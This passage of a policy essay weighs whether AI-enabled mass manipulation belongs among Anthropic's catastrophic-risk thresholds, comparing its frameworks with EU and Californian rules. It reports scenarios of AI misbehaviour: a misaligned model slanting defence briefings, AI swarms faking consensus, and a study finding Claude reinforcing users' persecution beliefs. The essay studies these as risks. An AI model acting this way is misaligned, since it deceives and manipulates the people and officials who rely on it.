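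Six days before the new tiers appeared, Anthropic had published version 3.0 of the RSP without the persuasion footnote. It may have planned the two changes together, to move persuasion from its voluntary policy to its compliance document. It moved at least one other subject that way. Zhu found that Anthropic removed commitments on security audits from the RSP in the same rewrite and kept a weaker form of them in the FCF, and that its announcement did not connect the two.

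By Zhu's count, that was one of 27 material changes in the rewrite that Anthropic did not identify in its account, even in general terms. The count is approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The audit example is more reliable, since anyone can compare the two texts. That example makes a planned move plausible for persuasion too, though the dates could be close only because both documents were due for revision at the same time.

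In August 2025, Anthropic listed election integrity among the other subjects it studied on its Transparency Hub, a web page on how it meets its public commitments, and mentioned no compliance framework. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added the December announcement's description of the FCF to the page almost word for word, but with "and harmful manipulation" included in the list of risks. Election integrity was still among the other subjects.

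The table compares the risks in the two sets of rules with those in Anthropic's documents. The Code column follows METR's sample framework.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | FCF, July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
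| Cyberattacks | Yes | Without human oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | No | Part of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No | No |

The FCF matches the European Code in every row, even in treating automated research as a form of loss of control. Anthropic also uses the Code's terms "systemic risk" and "harmful manipulation" in the changelog, whereas the RSP footnote had referred to "highly persuasive AI models". This is strong circumstantial evidence that Anthropic took the harmful manipulation category from the Code.

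### What the manipulation tiers cover

Tier 2, the higher of Anthropic's manipulation levels, is much narrower than the Code's target because it requires, among other things, that a model can run a deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight. Suppose a propaganda office uses a model to do the work of 200 writers, while 20 employees choose the themes and approve the posts. The model clearly helps the office reach a large population. But if the employees do a third of the supervision that a fully human operation would need, the model has not shown the independence that Tier 2 requires. Most of the influence operations Anthropic has caught looked more like this office than like an AI system working alone.

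Anthropic may have chosen independence as the criterion because it can test for independence. A simulated campaign can show how much a model does without help. How much a model enables people is a matter of degree, and measuring it would mean comparing the same campaign with and without the model. An independent model would also remove one of the main limits on influence operations, the number of people available to run them. Still, a model could greatly increase manipulation while remaining below Tier 2.

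Anthropic called the tiers "nascent", much as Google DeepMind calls its own manipulation threshold exploratory. Six months after introducing the tiers, Anthropic could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2. Under the Code, a signatory has to decide whether the risk is acceptable even when a test is inconclusive. It could reasonably accept the risk because of its safeguards, but it would have to give its reasons to the AI Office.

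METR's sample framework also has developers define at least one level beyond what their current models can do and estimate when a model might reach it. If Anthropic followed that approach and concluded that a model had reached Tier 2, it would need to describe an even more dangerous level of manipulation.

### The laws Anthropic asked for

In June 2026, three months after it introduced the manipulation tiers, Anthropic proposed its own rules for frontier AI, written mainly for the US federal government. It left manipulation off the list of risks developers would have to test for, which suggests its European duties had not changed its view of which risks matter most.

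Anthropic proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and have independent evaluators examine each listed risk. Under one of its enforcement options, a government agency could fine a developer or block its next release if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe in a listed category. Because manipulation is not listed, a developer would face none of these requirements or penalties over a highly manipulative model unless the manipulation contributed to a listed risk.

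Anthropic recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but this does not fully explain why manipulation is missing. Anthropic also listed automated research, which is not among SB 53's routes to harm, because such research could speed up or worsen the other three risks. It was therefore willing to go beyond the Californian law for a danger it considered important enough, but did not do so for manipulation.

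The list is an imperfect guide to Anthropic's priorities, however. It omits chemical weapons, for which the RSP has a threshold, and Anthropic expected that the set of risks might need to change as understanding of frontier AI improved. Manipulation also raises a problem in American law that pathogens do not, because an agency that could block a model for being too persuasive would come close to regulating political speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, but even a company that took the risk of manipulation seriously could sensibly leave it out of a federal bill on these grounds.

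### Whether the law changed anything

Anthropic treated the listing as more than a formality. In April 2026, the month after it wrote the tiers, it introduced its test of simulated influence campaigns in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic designed that card to cover tests under both the RSP and the FCF, and it again assessed risk under both documents when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

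Anthropic might have built the campaign test anyway. It had measured persuasion in 2024, when no law required it to, and it had good reason to learn what propagandists could do with its newest models. But because the framework included a written level, Anthropic had to say publicly where each model stood in relation to it, even when the answer was as uncertain as it was for Mythos 5.1. Nothing in the RSP would have led it to make that judgement.

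There is also good evidence that Anthropic's priorities stayed the same. In the months after it wrote the tiers, Anthropic revised the RSP four times and published a new Risk Report without adding manipulation to either. It describes the FCF as a way to comply with the law, and the RSP as reflecting "what we believe best practices should be", even where that goes beyond legal requirements. So Anthropic was free to include manipulation in the RSP and chose not to.

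Zhu's copy of the FCF changelog has two later entries. In June 2026 Anthropic revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons to better reflect its threat models, and in July it changed the research threshold again to match version 3.4 of the RSP. Neither entry mentions manipulation. The FCF's research threshold benefits from Anthropic's work on its voluntary policy, the RSP, but the RSP has no manipulation threshold that could lead to similar improvements.

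The law therefore seems to have changed what Anthropic measures more than what it prioritises. That is still a gain, and the tiers may be more binding than an RSP threshold in one respect. Since February 2026, crossing an RSP threshold has not committed Anthropic to delaying a release in most circumstances. But under SB 53, a company that departs from its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is even less clear for manipulation, because California requires a framework only for catastrophic risks, and most manipulation falls outside the state's definition of such risks.

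The public, however, gets less information than it would if the RSP had a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic would then have to discuss manipulation in its Risk Reports, including its overall view of the danger and any noteworthy lapses in its safeguards. SB 53 requires a public report before each new frontier model, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this report has to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, so it need not cover most manipulation. The fullest account of how Anthropic judges the risk may be in its reports to the AI Office, which it does not have to publish in full.

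## Whether mass manipulation could be catastrophic

European rules require Anthropic to assess harmful manipulation, but a risk can deserve regulation without being catastrophic in the RSP's sense. Critics have described four ways manipulation could become catastrophic. Researchers who study elections mostly doubt that AI persuasion is powerful enough, and the evidence from open democracies supports them so far. Evidence is much scarcer for countries without a free press and for changes that take decades.

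### Using persuasion to take or keep power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone who tries this today needs help from many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI systems could do much of their work. The danger is greater if those systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built such loyalty into them, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful models.

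Persuasion would play a supporting part in a seizure of power. A president who planned to cancel an election could use AI to identify wavering generals and judges, prepare a different argument for each, and flood the public with reasons to accept it. This would achieve little without control of the army or the main offices of state, but it could reduce the number of people who resisted.

Persuasion may matter more for keeping power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even autocratic governments have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They think the need for an educated population helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to give its citizens a say. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise.

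Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers this danger only where very fast research concentrates power in a few hands.

### AI swarms and public judgement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes swarms of AI-controlled accounts as a threat to public debate. The accounts keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal and adapt to how people respond. A swarm can operate across several platforms with little human oversight.

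The accounts would first settle into many separate online communities. They would then begin to express the same view in different words, so that real members thought they saw a broad consensus. Many of these members would move towards that view, because people often give more weight to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.

This could do harm even if no single post was very persuasive. A crowd's average judgement can be better than an expert's, but only if people's errors are largely independent and so cancel out. If n people each make an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then:

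Typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose 1,000 people estimate what share of postal votes are fraudulent, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average will typically be wrong by about 3.2 points, and asking more people will hardly help. Errors in real crowds are never fully independent, so a swarm would be responsible only for the correlation it added.

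In the most extreme version of the argument, swarms of fake accounts spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices. As trust falls, more people accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting its certified result. Exposing the swarms might not repair the damage, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may also stop trusting real ones.

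Swarms could also influence people who never see their posts. Schroeder and colleagues believe some propagandists already write mainly for the software that collects training data for AI models. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. A chatbot trained on that material could repeat its claims to a much larger audience.

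The team presents these steps as conditional. Growing scepticism about unverified content or a return to professional journalism could weaken the effect. Platforms also have a commercial reason to intervene before users leave, though perhaps only as much as it takes to keep them. The last step also requires an officeholder who wants to postpone the election and has the power to do it, so a swarm could make a seizure of power easier but could not carry one out.

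### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society without anyone planning a takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott a company and voters can remove a government. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, people lose this leverage. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to those that don't, and companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that speed up the change. Eventually people may be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to get the resources they need to survive.

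This account covers manipulation mainly in its discussion of culture. Societies slowly learn to recognise new dangers, as they did with spam email and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will produce new conspiracy theories and extreme ideologies faster than people can learn to resist them. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its own followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread such an ideology without human followers.

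Manipulation is still only a contributing cause, since economic competition drives most of the change and would continue even if every AI system were honest. The account in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on a long chain of social changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar account for not fully working out the social mechanisms, and notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment or political turmoil might cut off the investment that progress depends on.

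### A misaligned model that sways decision-makers

A model could cause a catastrophe without a mass audience if a few powerful people relied on it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers models that manipulate decisions inside governments or AI companies. A model might do this because it pursues dangerous goals, either consistently or in certain situations, or because it makes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high.

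For example, a model that wrote briefings for a defence ministry could repeatedly understate the risks of one option. Each briefing might look reasonable, and officials would believe they had reached the decision themselves.

Anthropic thought serious harm of this kind very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people stayed heavily involved in reviewing it. It thought such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though this would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. This is the only one of the four routes that the RSP covers directly.

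### Why sceptics expect modest effects

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, so a larger supply should make little difference. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see very little misinformation. AI could also make reliable news more appealing, and they estimated that it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable news for the net effect to favor misinformation.

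The elections of 2024 gave them some support. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. In India, researchers collected 2 million WhatsApp messages and found that fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral ones contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI had produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections.

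Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral. A pro-Russian candidate won, and some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay think widespread distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia better explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

They also doubt that people will be easy to manipulate through close relationships with chatbots. Long-term couples have years to persuade each other, yet researchers have found little evidence that partners argue each other into new political views. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot's operator might have a hidden political goal, which a partner rarely does.

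Counts of detected AI content are weak evidence against swarms in particular, because fact-checkers can identify a fake video but might never detect a network of accounts posting ordinary-looking text. Simon and Altay concede that the evidence doesn't rule out subtler effects, which are harder to measure. But they argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, there would still have been signs, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results.

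The evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in 2023. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since examined the risks to African countries in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Smaller elections are another gap in the evidence. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes an archive of political AI content built partly to cover local and state races, where some expect AI to matter more.

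The technology has also changed since 2024. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". By September 2026, Anthropic had caught operators using Claude to impersonate an activist in private chats with his contacts. That shows such deception is possible, but not that anyone can do it to millions of people.

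### Potential damage and likelihood

Anthropic's first criterion combines how much damage a threat could do with how likely that damage is. All the probabilities and harms in the following example are invented.

Suppose that in a given year an AI-assisted biological attack has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so its expected damage is $10 billion. AI-enabled manipulation has a 5% chance of causing a $40 billion loss through fraud or a bank run, which comes to $2 billion. It also has a 0.02% chance, or one in 5,000, of ending self-government in a country with 100 million people and a $5 trillion economy. If V is the value of what that country loses, then:

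Expected damage from manipulation = $2 billion + 0.0002 × V

The table shows three ways to value the loss, without giving future years less weight.

| What counts as the loss | V | Expected damage from manipulation | Compared with the biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of economic output for 20 years | $5 trillion | $3 billion | Lower |
| $20,000 per person per year for 20 years | $40 trillion | $10 billion | Equal |
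| $20,000 per person per year for 100 years | $200 trillion | $42 billion | Higher |

The probabilities are the same in every row, so the ranking changes only with the value placed on self-government and how long people go without it. Neither is easy to estimate. Economists can infer the value of reducing the risk of death from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work, but there is no similar market for the right to choose a government.

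How long the loss lasts matters as much as the yearly value. Spain, Argentina and many other countries have regained democracy after years of dictatorship, so 20 years is a more natural assumption than 100. A loss of 100 years is more plausible if AI removes the pressures that helped people regain power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the worst case, the loss would never end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. This could happen even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

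The result also depends heavily on the probability, as it does for any very rare outcome. If the chance of losing self-government were one in 50,000, the figure in the last row would fall from $42 billion to $6 billion, below the figure for the biological attack.

Established safety standards offer little help because they mostly measure harm in deaths. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, suggests that Anthropic borrow risk limits from other industries. In those industries, the highest acceptable chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Those limits would not cover a peaceful but permanent end to free elections, though the paper does allow for limits expressed in words where a risk is hard to quantify.

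Anthropic evidently gives some weight to self-government. In its February report, it noted that faster AI development could reduce risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It had also made automated research a priority, partly because such research could affect the balance of power. Anthropic would have had less reason to do either if it counted only deaths and lost output.

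Too little potential damage is therefore a poor reason to leave manipulation out, at least for anyone who values self-government highly. Low likelihood is a better reason, since each route the critics describe requires several uncertain steps. But uncertainty alone did not exclude other threats, since Anthropic prioritized novel chemical and biological weapons despite calling them "an inherently uncertain threat model."

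### How much AI adds

Anthropic also weighs how much AI adds to a threat. The sceptics have a strong case that it adds little to public propaganda. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of AI use in elections worldwide, which found that about half the uses weren't deceptive and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay regard politicians who lie and break democratic norms as a greater danger than any technology.

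Attention may limit propaganda much as access to materials limits nuclear weapons, because people would have no more time to read even if a model wrote a million more posts. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that the difficulty of reaching people limits misinformation more than the difficulty of creating content does.

AI adds more to a manipulation campaign when it can hold conversations and run accounts on its own. A human operator can maintain only a few convincing friendships with strangers at once, whereas a swarm of AI accounts could maintain thousands and learn from every reply. Popular chatbots also already reach a large audience. Millions of people now use them to find information about elections, as Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

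That gives unusual power to the companies that run the chatbots. Simon and Altay cannot rule out that a company might slant its own system for political reasons, though they expect all but the subtlest attempts to be noticed and cause a backlash. Anthropic could not deal with this danger by banning customers, because the manipulator would be the company or someone with authority over it.

This criterion supports leaving out fake news sites and mass posting, because AI mostly makes those old activities cheaper. The same reasoning does not apply to holding private conversations at large scale, running autonomous swarms or slanting a popular chatbot, which people could not do on the same scale without AI.

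### What history suggests

A record of little past harm would lower manipulation's priority, but the history of propaganda includes both enormous harm and repeated failure.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the effect by comparing nearby villages that were otherwise similar, except that hills blocked the signal in some of them. The broadcasts appeared to account for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence. They also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

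The genocide killed at least half a million people. If deaths were proportional to participation, the broadcasts contributed to about 50,000 of them, far more than the thousands in Anthropic's first definition of catastrophe.

Other researchers give the radio less weight. The political scientist Scott Straus studied the timing, reach and content of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its effects mattered only within a wider context of violence. His conclusion is compatible with the finding above, since propaganda could have drawn in tens of thousands of people after others had organised the killing.

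Research on elections suggests otherwise. In work that Simon and Altay cite, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and found that, on average, campaign contact had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. An eight-month online advertising campaign targeting 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they detected no change in turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

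Schroeder and colleagues report that the Twitter campaign Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. They believe the cost and slow pace of human work limited the campaign, and that AI could remove those limits. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of votes and opinions could miss.

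The difference between Rwanda and these elections probably has more to do with the circumstances than the messages. RTLM broadcast during a civil war, with a government and militias ready to act on its broadcasts. American voters hear from both sides, and most have long-standing party loyalties. A campaign experiment also measures only the effect of one more message on people who have already seen hundreds.

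Judging by this record, the worst danger comes from a group that already has armed supporters and can silence its critics. That description fits the coup scenario better than a foreign troll farm. The historical criterion supports leaving out election interference in countries with a free press much more strongly than it supports leaving out incitement to mass violence or propaganda by a government that controls the media.

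AI might also change the pattern. In experiments, conversations with models have shifted people's views much more than advertisements usually do, which is at least a specific reason to expect a difference. Anthropic relied on a similar argument for biological weapons, which terrorists have rarely used. But in that case Anthropic could explain which missing skill AI would give attackers, whereas nobody has shown that a conversation can lead someone to take part in political violence.

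### Preparing for other threats

Anthropic gives a threat more weight if working on it would help with other priorities, and manipulation meets this criterion fairly well. A test of whether a model can win people's trust and deceive them over several weeks would also help show whether the model could mislead its developer's staff. Methods for linking an influence operation's accounts might help find people who spread a weapons project across many accounts.

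Anthropic already studies deception because of misalignment and looks for coordinated misuse, so it could get much of the shared benefit without making manipulation a priority. This criterion slightly favours inclusion, but probably not enough to decide the question.

### Whether slow harm is easier to correct or to miss

Another of Anthropic's criteria is early warning, which is easier to get for propaganda than for a pathogen. Opponents can answer a campaign, journalists can expose it and platforms can remove its accounts. Misled voters can choose differently next time, and most of the persuasion measured in experiments fades within months. For a single campaign in an open society, this criterion is clearly a reason to leave persuasion out of the thresholds.

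People can correct a slow harm only if they notice it and can still respond. Manipulation can weaken both abilities. People who distrust journalists may ignore an exposé, and a government can ignore protests once it has captured the courts.

The usual signs of trouble may also be missing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which economies grow quickly and human art flourishes while people have less and less say over either, a loss that income and output figures would not show.

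Small harms can also build up without visible effect until something puts a society under strain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control this way, with minor disruptions weakening resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. If trust in a country's electoral commission fell from 80% to 40% over ten years, several elections with clear winners might still pass peacefully, but half the country might refuse to accept a result decided by 2,000 votes.

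*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how visible slow harm is to the people it affects. The team, which included Anthropic staff, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In another, it wrote whole series of romantic messages, which the users seemed to send almost unchanged.

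The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

That last finding means a company that relied on complaints for early warning would hear few from people who liked what was happening to them. Some regretted it later, including users who felt the messages they had sent weren't really their own.

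The rise is less certain than it looks, because different kinds of people may have begun to rate their conversations, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. They also studied how individuals use an assistant, not political manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues did detect the pattern, so a company that looks for slow harm can sometimes find it. But Anthropic can see only what happens on its own services. Falling trust in elections would show up in opinion polls and court cases, and its causes would include many companies' models along with politicians, broadcasters and real failures by officials. Nobody has agreed which of those signs should count as a warning or who would have to act on it, so the early-warning criterion gives little support for excluding a gradual loss of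 self-government.
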